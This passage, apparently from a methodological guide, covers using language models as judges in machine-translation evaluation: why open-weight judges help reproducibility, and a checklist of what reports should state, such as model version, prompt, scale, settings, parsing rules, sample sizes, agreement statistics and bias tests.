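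If others should be able to repeat a result in five years, an open-weight judge is the better choice, provided its agreement with human raters is close to that of the best closed model. If the closed model is clearly better, a user can report scores from both judges on the same translations, so that later researchers can at least rerun the open-weight one.

### What a report must state

- The model's exact version, such as "gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14", with the service and the dates of the runs. For an open-weight model, the file, its precision and the software.
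- The full prompt, including any examples, and whether it contained a reference.
- The scale, with the description of each point on it.
- The temperature and other settings, or the fact that the model doesn't allow users to set them.
- The rule for reading a score from a reply, and the number of retries and discarded segments. Almaghout and colleagues, for example, left out 1.1% to 7.3% of the segments in their datasets because at least one judge's reply was unreadable.
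- The number of systems, source segments, judgments per segment and human-rated translations, and how the sample was drawn.
- The raters' agreement with each other and the judge's agreement with them, both with confidence intervals, and any correction for each system.
- The results of tests for position, verbosity and self-preference bias, with a note on any system that shares a model family with the judge or that its developers tuned on the judge's scores.
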